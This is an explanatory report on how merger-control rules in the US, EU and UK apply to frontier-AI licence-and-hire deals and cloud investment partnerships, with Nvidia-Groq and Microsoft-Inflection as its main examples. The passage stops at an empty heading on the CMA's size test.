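# Merger control, acqui-hires and cloud partnerships in frontier AI

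## What is merger control, and which AI deals escape it?

Merger control is the set of rules under which a public authority may examine a combination of businesses and then block it or attach conditions. Governments wrote most of these rules with ordinary takeovers in mind, where one company buys another. Some deals in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that build them, take a different form. A large technology company may hire a start-up's leading researchers and license its technology while the start-up continues to exist. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, may invest in an AI developer that then becomes one of its biggest customers. No company formally disappears in either case, and whether merger law applies depends on the details of the rules.

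### Why authorities look before a deal closes

Most mergers do little harm, and some do good. Merged companies may develop products more efficiently or make and distribute them at lower cost, and customers can end up with better goods. Harmful mergers weaken competition, often by creating or strengthening a dominant company. According to the European Commission's *Mergers Overview*, customers may then face higher prices, less choice or less innovation. An authority that reviews a deal in advance has to predict whether it will harm competition.

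In the United States, Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids an acquisition whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a ...". For six decades, though, companies could close a deal before the government had looked at it. Enforcers objected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), that consumers bore the harm while long lawsuits ran. Supporters of advance review compared unwinding a completed merger to "trying to unscramble an omelet". Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act), which requires the parties to a large deal to send the government information about it and wait, usually 30 days, before they close. The companies remain separate during the wait, so an authority that objects only has to keep them separate, not unwind a merger.

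### Notification and legality

Whether the parties must notify a deal is a separate question from whether the deal is lawful. In the United States, the duty to notify depends mostly on size. Parties notify both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which enforce federal merger law and decide between them which one will investigate. The size thresholds change each year with national output. Under the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), in force since 17 February, a purchase of shares or assets worth more than $535.5 million generally requires notice whatever the parties' size. If the purchase is worth more than $133.9 million but not more than $535.5 million, the parties must file only if they are big enough. Roughly, one side needs $267.8 million in annual sales or assets and the other $26.8 million. Purchases worth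 $133.9 million or less need no filing.

Section 7 has no minimum deal size. If the only two makers of a medical device merged for $90 million, they would not have to file, yet the deal might well be illegal. A supermarket chain that bought a shipping line for $3 billion would have to file and wait, though very probably nobody would object.

Reportable deals make up only about 15–20% of American deal activity, according to an FTC analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service. In a February 2026 ruling on a dispute over the notification form, a federal court in Texas noted that 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation or further request from the agencies. Preliminary FTC data show 260 reported transactions in November 2026, up from 202 in October (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). That same month, the FTC and 13 states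 announced a suit to stop Covetrus from buying MWI Veterinary Supply for $3.5 billion. Congress had this kind of case in mind in 1976, with a formal purchase, a known price and a challenge before closing.

The FTC and the Justice Department can challenge a merger after it has closed, even if they earlier let it through or it was too small to notify, although they rarely do. In January 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that the agency can examine AI-style deals in which a company hires all of a start-up's employees, even if nobody filed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). He also warned companies against using "creative deal structures" to avoid notice. This is one commissioner's account of his own agency's powers, and a judge might read the statute more narrowly. Even if he is right, the FTC would have to find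 out about an unreported deal by itself, with no waiting period to delay the parties, and might well not do so until the staff had moved.

### The European and British versions

In the European Union, whether a deal must be notified depends on control and sales. The European Commission reviews "concentrations", which EU law defines as lasting changes in the control of a business. A minority stake is enough if it gives the buyer decisive influence, for instance through a veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* describes a case in which a 23.93% stake was enough because the other shareholders were scattered and seldom came to meetings. A fixed-term arrangement can also count as lasting if the term is long enough.

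The European Commission's *Mergers procedures* sets out two versions of the sales thresholds. In the main version, the merging firms together need worldwide turnover (annual sales) above €5 billion, and at least two of them need more than €250 million each within the EU. The alternative lowers these figures to €2.5 billion worldwide and €100 million each within the EU, but adds minimum sales in at least three member states. Neither version applies if every firm earns more than two thirds of its EU turnover in one and the same country. A deal that meets both the control test and a sales test needs the Commission's clearance before the parties may close it.

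These tests do not take the price of the deal into account. In an acquisition, both companies must meet the EU-wide turnover figure, so a start-up with talented researchers but few paying customers in Europe falls below it even if the buyer pays billions. The American threshold is based on the value of the transaction and would cover the same purchase. Member states' authorities may review mergers below the EU thresholds under their own national rules, or ask the Commission to take over a case under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. According to the law firm Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), the Commission encourages them to make such requests for deals built around hiring.

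When the Commission reviews a deal, the legal test is whether it would significantly impede effective competition. More than 90% of cases end in the first phase of review, generally without conditions. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that over 99% of past mergers won approval. In December 2026 the Commission adopted new guidelines for deals notified from 1 January 2027. They cover, for the first time, takeovers in which the buyer may want to shut down a product that a rival is still developing. AI start-ups are an obvious place to look for such cases. But guidelines of this sort govern how the Commission judges a deal, and they don't change the sales thresholds.

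Companies in Britain generally do not have to report a merger to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), even when it meets the criteria for an investigation. They take a risk by not reporting, because the CMA can investigate after the deal has closed. Its staff scan the news and other sources for unreported mergers, and it takes complaints from customers and competitors. Companies that expect no difficulty can send a five-page briefing paper and ask whether the CMA has questions. However, a small group of powerful digital firms must report certain mergers under a 2024 statute.

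The British test for jurisdiction asks whether there is a "relevant merger situation". As the CMA's *Mergers* (2025) explains, two enterprises must cease to be distinct, which means that they come under common ownership or control, and the deal must be recent enough (four months from closing is the usual limit). It must also meet one of three size tests:

- The business that changes hands has UK turnover above £100 million.
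- The two businesses together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, the deal adds to that share, and at least one of them has UK turnover above £10 million.
- One party has a share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection with the UK.

The last of these, the "hybrid" test, is well suited to deals between a large technology company and a young AI firm, because it sets no minimum for the young firm's sales and does not require the two to compete. Parliament also used to set separate size thresholds for takeovers in certain fields, including artificial intelligence, but removed them when it gave national-security screening its own statute.

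"Control" also has a broader meaning in Britain than elsewhere. The lowest level that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy on how it behaves in its market. An investor may have it without a majority or any say in daily business, and the CMA need not show that the investor ever used it. Whether a cloud provider's stake in an AI developer meets such tests depends on the facts and contracts, as does whether a team that moves to another company counts as an "enterprise".

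The FTC and the Justice Department have to persuade a federal court to stop a merger, but the Commission can prohibit one itself, and the companies may then appeal to the EU's courts. In Britain, a group of independent experts from the CMA's panel decides the cases that go to an in-depth investigation.

### What AI developers need, and two ways to supply it

A company that trains frontier models needs data, compute (processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips) and a great deal of money to pay for that compute before customers bring in revenue. It also needs people who know how to run a training project at that scale, and there are few of them. Then it has to sell the result, often to businesses that already buy their software through a large cloud provider. The biggest technology companies have plenty of chips, cash and customers, but they may lack a particular research team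 or a first-rate model. A trade suits both sides, and they can make one without a takeover. Researchers can resign and accept new jobs, while the start-up can license its technology, rent chips or sell a small stake.

American antitrust law was built to restrain steel, oil and railroad trusts. As Torys points out, these trusts owned heavy plant, and anyone who wanted the plant had to buy it or buy the company. Much of the value of a modern technology firm lies in its specialised workers and the software they write. A buyer that gets those may have little use for the rest, such as the brand, the unfinished products and the obligations to customers. Meador has raised the less innocent possibility that firms hire talent to keep it away from rivals. In February 2026, several US senators complained to the FTC and the Justice Department that these deals are effectively mergers and appear designed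 to avoid the usual scrutiny.

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires many of its key staff without buying the start-up, which continues to exist and keeps its licence income. The standard example is Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection, an American AI start-up, in which Microsoft hired the core team and licensed the intellectual property. "Acqui-hire" originally meant buying a company mainly for its employees, often to salvage something from a failed start-up. American officials now call licence-and-hire deals "reverse acquihires", while many lawyers use "acqui-hire" for both kinds of deal.

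In a cloud investment partnership, a cloud provider invests in an AI developer, and the developer buys computing services from the provider. The provider often also gains the right to use or sell the developer's models. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the best-known example. The two companies remain separate and may even compete for the same customers, so a competition authority has to examine how much influence the investment and the computing contract give the provider over the developer.

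Both kinds of deal can avoid the American notification rules, which apply to purchases of voting shares or assets. Hiring people is, on its face, neither, and a non-exclusive licence lets the owner keep the technology and license it to others. Investors can also buy convertible securities, which turn into shares later, generally without filing, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In a March 2026 request for public comment, the FTC (2026) and the Justice Department reported an increase in unreported deals that have "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant" (quoted in Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry Into HSR Act Premerger Notification*, 2026). They said some companies may be choosing these structures to avoid filing. With convertible securities, the filing may come at conversion, and the agencies warned that by then they would be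 reviewing a closed deal that had "already eliminated a competitor from the market".

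## How does a licence-and-hire deal work?

A licence-and-hire deal combines several ordinary contracts: a licence, job offers and usually a payout, in which the start-up passes much of the licence fee to its shareholders. Sometimes the buyer also takes a stake in the start-up. The clearest example is the deal that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and Groq, an American chip start-up, announced on 24 December 2025. It was Nvidia's largest deal on record, and its terms are unusually well documented because Nvidia had to account for the money.

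### Nvidia and Groq, step by step

Groq designed chips for inference, which means running a trained model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. Fortune (2025) explained that this is the stage at which AI starts to earn revenue. Nvidia's general-purpose chips handle both training and inference. Groq's "language processing units" handled only inference, and Groq claimed that they were up to ten times more energy-efficient at running large language models. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, had earlier helped design Google's AI chip. Three months before the deal, Groq raised $750 million at a valuation of about $6.9 billion, according to CNBC's *Nvidia buying AI chip startup Groq's assets for about $20 billion*.

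Groq gave Nvidia a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology, which lets Nvidia build products with the designs. Nvidia presented an inference processor based on Groq's technology in March 2026, and by August it reported that the product, Groq 3 LPX, was in full production.

**The job offers.** Groq's announcement said that Ross, its president Sunny Madra and "other members of the Groq team" would join Nvidia. Nvidia's accounts mention "certain Groq employees". Neither phrase gives a number, but Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that about 90% of the staff were moving. Simon Edwards, the finance chief, became chief executive of the remaining company, which kept its cloud service, GroqCloud. Another chip company could still ask Groq for a licence, but it would get the designs without most of the people who know how to develop them further.

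Published reports put Nvidia's payment in the Groq deal at either $20 billion or $17 billion, and nobody has reconciled the two. The first figure came from Alex Davis, whose firm had invested in Groq, and Axios' sources confirmed it. The second matches Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which records $13 billion paid at closing and another $4 billion, including interest, due within a year. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026) suggested that the higher figure might include the cost of hiring the staff. This is plausible, since Nvidia promised many of them its own shares, but it is still a guess.

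In its accounts, Nvidia valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It booked the other $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a purchase price that a company cannot assign to identifiable assets, and attributed this mainly to the workforce and the future development of the licensed technology. So about 85% of the recorded value was for something other than the existing designs. Under Nvidia's accounting policy, goodwill arises when it acquires a business rather than a set of assets, which is somewhat at odds with its description of the deal as a licence. Merger law has its own definitions, however, and the accounting treatment doesn't determine whether the deal meets them. Nvidia also reported that it had bought no shares, customer contracts or existing products.

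Investors in a start-up usually make money by selling their shares, but Groq's investors kept theirs and still received cash. According to Axios, most shareholders were to get a payment per share based on the $20 billion valuation, with about 85% up front, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of 2026.

Start-up staff usually earn their shares over several years, and shares they have already earned are "vested". Groq employees who moved to Nvidia received cash for their vested shares. For their unvested shares, they got Nvidia stock, priced at the same valuation, which they earn over time. About 50 people had their entire packages paid out in cash. Staff who stayed at Groq also got cash for their vested shares, plus a package that gives them a financial stake in the remaining company. Groq also waived the usual rule that employees earn no shares in their first year.

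The details matter because staff who hold shares often need a sale to make money from them. If a buyer simply hired the founders, everyone else could be left with shares in a company that had lost its leaders. Groq's terms avoided most of this problem and gave the engineers who moved to Nvidia a reason to stay until their new stock vested.

**Release from legal claims.** A company that hires a competitor's engineers usually risks being sued if they use their old employer's trade secrets. The licence removes much of this risk because it gives Nvidia permission to use Groq's technology. Non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival, were probably a smaller problem because Groq is based in California, where nearly all such clauses are void. A start-up in another state might have to release its staff from them, and a buyer might also ask the start-up to promise not to sue over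 the hiring. Groq's announcement and the note on the deal in Nvidia's accounts mention no such promise, though the contract may contain one.

Nvidia took no shares in Groq when it obtained the company's technology and staff in December 2025. By August 2026, it had invested in the remaining company through a funding round that valued it at $3.5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*.

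### The other deals

Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 set the pattern, and the biggest technology companies have used versions of it since. Most of these deals appear in the senators' February letter to the American agencies, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The terms of the Covariant deal come from Amazon's announcement.

| Date | Buyer and start-up | Sum | Staff hired | Licence | Stake | Who stayed |
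|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection (chatbots) | About $650 million | Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff | Inflection's models | None reported in the deal | A minority of the staff |
| June 2024 | Amazon, Adept (AI agents) | No official figure | Co-founders and part of the team | Adept's technology | None reported | The rest of the team |
| August 2024 | Google, Character.AI (companion chatbots) | No official figure | Co-founders and some researchers | Its language models | None reported | Most of the staff |
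| August 2024 | Amazon, Covariant (software for robots) | No official figure | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | Non-exclusive, for its robotics models | None reported | About three quarters of the staff |
| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI (training data) | $14.3 billion | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and other senior people | None reported | 49% | Most of the staff |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf (coding assistant) | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and research staff | Non-exclusive | None reported | The rest, whose company Cognition bought that month |
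| September 2025 | Nvidia, Enfabrica (chips that link AI processors) | Over $900 million in cash and stock | Chief executive Rochan Sankar and others | Non-exclusive | Nvidia had been an investor since 2023 | The rest of the staff |
| December 2025 | Nvidia, Groq (inference chips) | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder, president and about 90% of the staff | Non-exclusive | None at the time; Nvidia joined a later round | New chief executive and about 10% of the staff |
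| August 2026 | Nvidia, Poolside (coding models) | $6 billion licence plus $1 billion investment | Offers to 109 people | Non-exclusive | $1 billion at a $12 billion valuation | All three founders |

Prices in these deals have been well below or well above the companies' recent valuations. Microsoft paid Inflection a $650 million licence fee, half of the roughly $1.3 billion Inflection had raised less than a year earlier at a valuation of $4 billion. In three other deals, Nvidia paid more for a licence and some of the staff than investors had recently thought the entire company was worth. Enfabrica received more than $900 million, although investors had valued it at around $600 million in late 2024 (Shibu, 2025, *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia*). Groq got at least twice its September valuation. Poolside's licence fee was double its previous valuation, which Forkast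 gives as $3 billion.

An acquirer normally pays a premium over the last valuation because it gets the whole company. In these deals, the buyer left behind the products, the customers and usually the company's name. Either investors had badly undervalued these start-ups, or the licence and the team were nearly all that Nvidia wanted from them. Nvidia may also have put a high value on keeping them from anyone else.

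The Scale AI deal differs from the others because Meta bought 49% of the company's shares and hired its chief executive to run a new AI laboratory, with no reported licence. Strictly speaking, that makes it a minority investment with some hiring. The senators still grouped it with the other deals, as did a September 2026 article by NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general. The article defines a "reverse acquihire" loosely, as some combination of hiring, licensing, investment or partnership that stops short of buying the company.

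### Why Poolside is hard to classify

Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff left for Microsoft, whereas Poolside's three founders are staying. Poolside has $1 billion of new money and told investors in a letter that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". It still owns the "Model Factory", the software it uses to build models, and may license it to others. On that description, Poolside looks like a healthy company with a very good customer.

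Poolside's technical team seems unlikely to stay intact. About a month before the deal, Poolside's chief executive, Eiso Kant, said on a podcast that fewer than 70 people built its model and that fewer than 115 worked across engineering and research. Nvidia made offers to 109 people. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026) reports that the offers went to engineers, who would work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own family of models. If most of them accept, Poolside will have kept its founders but lost nearly everyone who can build a model. The comparison is rough, because Kant was describing who had worked on one project and some of the engineers may decline.

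Poolside had also stopped building frontier models before the deal. It told investors that it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, missed the deadline and lost the cluster. It plans to pass the whole $6 billion licence fee to investors by the end of 2027. The founders have said they are not ready to share their new plans.

Which licence-and-hire deals a rule covers depends on which of these facts it uses. A rule that applied when the founders leave would cover Inflection, Windsurf and Groq, but not Poolside. A rule based on the share of all employees hired would cover Inflection and Groq but not Covariant, where Amazon took about a quarter. For Poolside, the result might depend on whether the count included staff at its data-centre business, which it spun out in January 2026. A rule that required a purchase of shares would cover Scale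 AI and possibly Poolside, where $1 billion at a $12 billion valuation buys a little under 8%, but not Inflection.

Companies could also easily adjust to any of these rules. A founder can stay on as chief executive of a company with hardly any engineers, and a buyer can hire 45% of the staff instead of 55%, or spread its offers over a year. NAAG's article points towards a broader inquiry into whether the start-up still has the people, technology, money and independence to carry on with what it was doing before. This is much closer to what matters for competition, but it is harder to apply, because a company could not tell from a simple count whether its deal was covered, and an authority would have to look into each case.

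### Why companies choose this structure

The senators who wrote to the agencies in February think the companies are dodging review. In March two of them, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). They argued that Nvidia had "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" and asked why it had not bought the company and whether it had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny.

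In January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in a television interview that the agency was beginning to examine licence-and-hire deals "to make sure they are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). He did not say that any company had done so.

The companies say little about why they chose a licence. Groq presented the agreement as a way to expand access to fast, cheap inference. Huang told Nvidia's staff that he planned to build Groq's processors into Nvidia's existing products to serve more kinds of customers. When the Justice Department's inquiry into the deal became public in September 2026, Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) quoted a spokesperson calling the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed".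 The Next Web pointed out that this defends the result but doesn't explain why Nvidia chose the structure. Poolside's letter explains why Poolside, as the seller, wanted the money, but not why Nvidia preferred a licence to a purchase.

In the United States, a company's reason for choosing a licence can matter legally. The senators cited a federal regulation that requires authorities to disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, and to apply the rules to the substance of the deal. The regulation could therefore apply to a company that used a licence to avoid filing, but not to one that wanted a licence for other reasons.

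Nvidia may have had several other reasons, one of which is speed. Groq's deal "came together quickly", according to CNBC's account of what Davis said, and Nvidia had paid the first $13 billion by 25 January 2026, a month after the announcement. The public heard about the Enfabrica deal a week after it had closed, when Sankar was already working at Nvidia. If Nvidia had bought either company, it would very probably have had to file and wait at least 30 days, and far longer if the agencies looked closely. Long waits are risky when the main asset is a group of people who could take other jobs. Poolside's lost cluster also shows how much a delay of a few weeks can hurt an AI company.

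It is hard to tell whether companies use these deals for speed or to avoid merger review, since the deals close quickly partly because nobody has to wait for the government. "We needed to avoid a filing" would sound worse in court than "we needed to close by January", but managers who say these things may be describing the same decision.

Buyers may also want to leave liabilities behind. A company that buys a start-up generally takes on its debts, leases, lawsuits and promises to customers. Nvidia took none of Groq's customer contracts or existing products. Forbes, quoted in NAAG's article, described the appeal as getting the benefit "without inheriting every loose end in the corporate attic". Avoiding liabilities is a good reason not to buy a company's shares, but a weaker reason to choose a licence, because a buyer can also purchase selected assets and leave most liabilities with the seller.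 The difference is that a large asset purchase has to be notified. Buyers might still have preferred a licence because it was simpler or because the seller wanted to keep its technology, and an investigator would need to check both explanations.

The buyer may instead want only the team. Nvidia's accounts for the Groq deal fit this quite well, because much of the price went to goodwill. But they don't show that the licence was a pretence, since Nvidia has put a product based on Groq's technology into full production. The Poolside licence is more puzzling. Nvidia has not explained why the Model Factory is worth $6 billion, and Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that the reason for such a large fee was unclear. If Nvidia makes little use of the software, the fee will look more like a payment to Poolside's shareholders for its engineers.

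Groq's case also gives some support to Commissioner Meador's suspicion that firms hire talent to keep it away from rivals. Warren and Blumenthal cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had been talking to Groq about its chips, and that the talks were "shut down" after the licensing deal. OpenAI later agreed to buy a large amount of inference capacity from Nvidia. This shows that the deal removed an option for one big customer, but not that Nvidia made the deal for that reason.

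### What evidence would tell the motives apart

Internal documents would be the best evidence of why a deal took this form. They could show whether the two sides first discussed an ordinary purchase, when they switched to a licence and what their lawyers and bankers wrote about the change. It would be fairly damning if a draft purchase agreement became a licence the day after someone estimated how long a review would take. If the seller had insisted on keeping its technology from the first meeting, that would point the other way. According to NAAG's article, the FTC relied heavily on emails in its case over Facebook's purchase of Instagram, including one in which Mark Zuckerberg allegedly wrote that "what we're really buying is time". That email was about why Facebook wanted the company, but investigators of a licence-and-hire deal would also need documents about why the buyer chose that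 form.

The licence itself can also be checked. Keeping the licence non-exclusive benefits the seller if other companies take one too. If none do, and the fee is far above what the technology would cost to recreate, the licence starts to look non-exclusive in name only. Nvidia estimated that recreating Groq's technology would cost $2.5 billion.

Comparisons between buyers are weaker evidence, but they are public. Every buyer in the table is a very large company that could expect close antitrust scrutiny. If liabilities and speed fully explained the structure, smaller companies should use it about as often. Two buyers made deals with Windsurf in the same month. Google licensed Windsurf's technology and hired its leaders, and the much smaller Cognition bought what was left outright. This fits the theory that large buyers use the structure to avoid merger review. It also fits the theory that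 Google only wanted the researchers while Cognition wanted the product and customers, so it is weak evidence for either.

The Next Web makes the related argument that Nvidia's deals become harder to treat as isolated commercial decisions once the same pattern appears more than once. That's true, but companies also reuse contracts that worked last time. A better test may come from Nvidia's talks with Rebellions, a Korean maker of inference chips that The Next Web describes as outside the reach of US merger review. If Nvidia tried to buy Rebellions outright after only licensing from its American rivals, US filing rules would look like a large part of the reason it chose licences. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Korea has its own merger rules.

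The most useful evidence on the Groq deal is probably in Nvidia's files, and the Justice Department has already sent Nvidia a formal request for information.

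## Does merger law cover a licence-and-hire deal?

The Justice Department may learn from Nvidia's files why the company chose a licence over a purchase. Whether it can act on that depends on whether merger law covers a non-exclusive licence combined with hiring most of a team. Authorities in Britain, Germany and Brussels each concluded that Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection was a merger in substance, but none of them stopped it. Britain's CMA cleared the deal, and the other two could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Europe. No American court has ruled on such a deal, and the duty to notify might cover it when the ban in Section 7 does not, or the reverse.

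### The American duty to notify

In a plain licence-and-hire deal the buyer takes no shares, so under the HSR Act the parties have to file only if it acquires assets. Staff may not count as assets. A company has contracts with its engineers but doesn't own them, and when they resign and sign with another company, their old employer has transferred nothing to the new one.

Technology is property, but a non-exclusive licence does not transfer it to the licensee. Lawyers often describe such a licence as a promise not to sue. An exclusive licence is close to a sale, because the owner gives up the right to use the technology or license it to anyone else. FTC staff have long treated an exclusive licence to make, use and sell a product as an acquisition of an asset, but they do not treat a non-exclusive licence as one. The licences in the Inflection, Windsurf and Groq deals are all non-exclusive,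 so under this approach none of them needed a filing, however large the fee.

Neither a licence nor hiring is normally an acquisition by itself, and the FTC has no rule on how to treat the two together. The agency asked about this in its 2026 request for public comment. MLex (2026) reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was still collecting views in June, but that he said billion-dollar deals of this kind make him "a little nervous".

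The FTC has changed its test for licences once, for drug companies. Its old approach covered a licence only if the licensee received all the rights to make, use and sell the drug. This missed many deals that gave the licensee exclusive rights to commercialise a drug but let the patent owner keep the right to manufacture it. Under a rule that the FTC adopted in 2013, a company acquires an asset when it receives "all commercially significant rights" to a drug patent, meaning that only the licensee may use the patent in a particular area of medicine or for a particular disease within it. The deal still counts as an acquisition if the owner keeps limited manufacturing rights or helps to develop and promote the drug. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, sued on the ground that the FTC could not single out one industry, but lost in the federal appeals court in Washington in 2015.

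The drug rule is a useful precedent because the FTC made it without a new statute. It treats a licence as a purchase if the buyer gets the commercially significant rights, even if the owner keeps others on paper. But the rule would not cover the Groq or Inflection deals. It applies only to pharmaceutical patents, while much of an AI start-up's value lies in unpatented code, trained models and know-how. It also requires exclusivity. If the FTC copied the rule for AI, it would cover a developer that gave one buyer sole rights to its models, but other companies could avoid it by making their licences non-exclusive. To cover a deal like Groq's, the FTC would have to consider whether anyone else could make much use of the technology after the engineers left.

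### The rule against avoidance

Section 801.90 of the HSR rules, the anti-avoidance regulation that the senators cited, may offer a way round the problem because it puts a deal's substance above its form.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010) gives the example of two companies that want to form a joint venture large enough to need a filing. One sets up a small company and sells half of its shares to the other for a trivial sum. Both then put in the rest of the money, relying on an exemption for shareholders who already own half. Each step on its own is exempt or too small to report, but the authorities treat the sequence as the formation of a joint venture, which needed a filing.

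The FTC staff have moved in the same direction on special dividends. These are cash payments a company makes to its shareholders, for example shortly before a sale, and they can lower the price the buyer pays. In 2003 the staff advised that such a dividend could never be an avoidance device. They later withdrew that advice, so a company can no longer rely on it when using a dividend to get under the filing threshold.

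Both examples contain an ordinary reportable deal once the device is disregarded. Groq is less clear, because without the legal structure Nvidia still has a licence and about 90% of a workforce. The authorities would still have to decide whether that is an acquisition of assets under the HSR Act. The government would have a much easier case if it found that Nvidia and Groq had agreed on a purchase and then relabelled it. Otherwise it would have to persuade a judge that a licence can be exclusive in practice because nobody else is in a position to use it. The large goodwill figure in Nvidia's own accounts would help a little with that argument.

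### The Justice Department's Groq inquiry

The Justice Department appears to be pursuing the avoidance theory. It opened its inquiry shortly after Nvidia and Groq announced their deal in December 2025. The inquiry became public on 9 September 2026, when the New York Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to unwind the deal.

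The department has not published its theory, so the remedies are the best clue to it. Fines are the usual penalty for failing to notify a deal, whereas a Section 7 case normally aims to block or undo one. If the Times' sources are right, Nvidia faces a very large dispute over whether it should have notified the deal, but not, at least so far, a claim that the deal harmed competition.

Nvidia's public reply does little to answer that kind of case. Its spokesperson said that the deal had promoted innovation, rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. All of this may be true, and it would matter a great deal under Section 7, but companies have to notify regulators of large deals whether or not they are harmful.

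The Next Web sketches a better legal answer for Nvidia, that the licence is non-exclusive, Groq still exists and its engineers may work where they like. It also expects the case to be hard to prove, because antitrust law generally focuses on whether control of a company has changed hands. That describes European merger law better than the HSR Act, which can cover a purchase of assets that gives the buyer no control of a company. The difficult question in the American case is whether Nvidia acquired any assets. Nvidia could also argue that it could hardly have known in 2025 that the FTC's reporting rules captured these deals, since the FTC was still asking the public in 2026 whether they did.

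No public report since September describes a lawsuit, a settlement or a decision to drop the inquiry.

### The wider reach of Section 7

Section 7 also uses the word "assets", but American courts have read it broadly. In 1960 a federal judge in New York held that Columbia Pictures had acquired assets when its subsidiary took an exclusive licence to distribute Universal's old films to television stations. The judge called the test "pragmatic" and said that "acquire" and "assets" were not technical terms in Section 7 and could cover a lease or a licence as well as a purchase.

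Read this way, Section 7 could apply to a deal that no company had to notify, which is consistent with Commissioner Meador's comments on talent deals, as reported by Bloomberg Law. But the Columbia licence was exclusive and involved no mass hiring, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover Inflection or Groq. It might well do so, since a pragmatic test lets a judge consider what the buyer actually received for its $17 billion or $20 billion.

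Even if the government won that argument, it would still have to prove that the deal may substantially lessen competition, as in any merger case. It could also avoid having to show an acquisition by suing under the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and applies to all kinds of licences. But it would then generally have to show that the agreement harmed competition or was likely to, which is harder than showing that it may.

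### Britain: a team can be an enterprise

A merger under British law requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct. The Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. A buyer can therefore take over an enterprise while the company that ran it continues to exist.

The CMA still has to distinguish a merger from ordinary purchases and hiring. It relies on a distinction that the UK Supreme Court drew in 2015 in a case about SeaFrance, a bankrupt cross-Channel ferry operator. Eurotunnel had bought SeaFrance's ships and resumed sailing them with many of the old crew, who had lost their jobs months earlier. A company acquires an enterprise, rather than "bare assets", if the people and equipment give it more than it would get by hiring and buying separately on the open market, because they had already worked together. The CMA also looks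 for "economic continuity", meaning that the old activity in some sense carries on under the buyer.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had only been recruiting, according to the CMA's decision of 4 September 2024, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. It said that Inflection's employees had each chosen to resign and accept an offer, that some had stayed or gone elsewhere, and that no offer depended on how many colleagues accepted. It said the licence was meant to let the new employees use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned its chatbot, Pi, and all its intellectual property, and could license them to anyone. Microsoft also argued that Inflection's business had not carried on inside Microsoft, because the people who moved were working on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

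The CMA rejected these arguments, mainly because AI models and chatbots, and the rights in them, soon lose their value without further development. The development team is therefore the core of the business. The CMA concluded that a team with the relevant know-how may be an enterprise even without other assets, and that almost all of Inflection's team had moved to Microsoft. The licence, which covered all of Inflection's technology for models and chatbots, reinforced the finding. Microsoft had also gained access to computing clusters, but the CMA did not need this to reach its conclusion.

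On continuity, the CMA relied on Microsoft's board papers, documents from both companies, and what Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told staff when the deal was announced. It found that the team would continue Inflection's consumer AI work while building Copilot. Microsoft had obtained a group with established projects and shared ways of working that could start at once. Microsoft could not have put together such a group by hiring people one at a time. The CMA kept most of the wording of these documents confidential, so outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is.

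The CMA also answered the argument that the employees had moved by individual choice. Before Microsoft made its job offers, Inflection and its shareholders had agreed to waive any claims over the hiring in return for a payment, and the offers were conditional on that agreement. The employees' new contracts did not change the economic reality that the core of the team had moved. Another agreement required Microsoft to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection to help their replacements, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Inflection had merely lost some staff.

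### How the CMA met its size test

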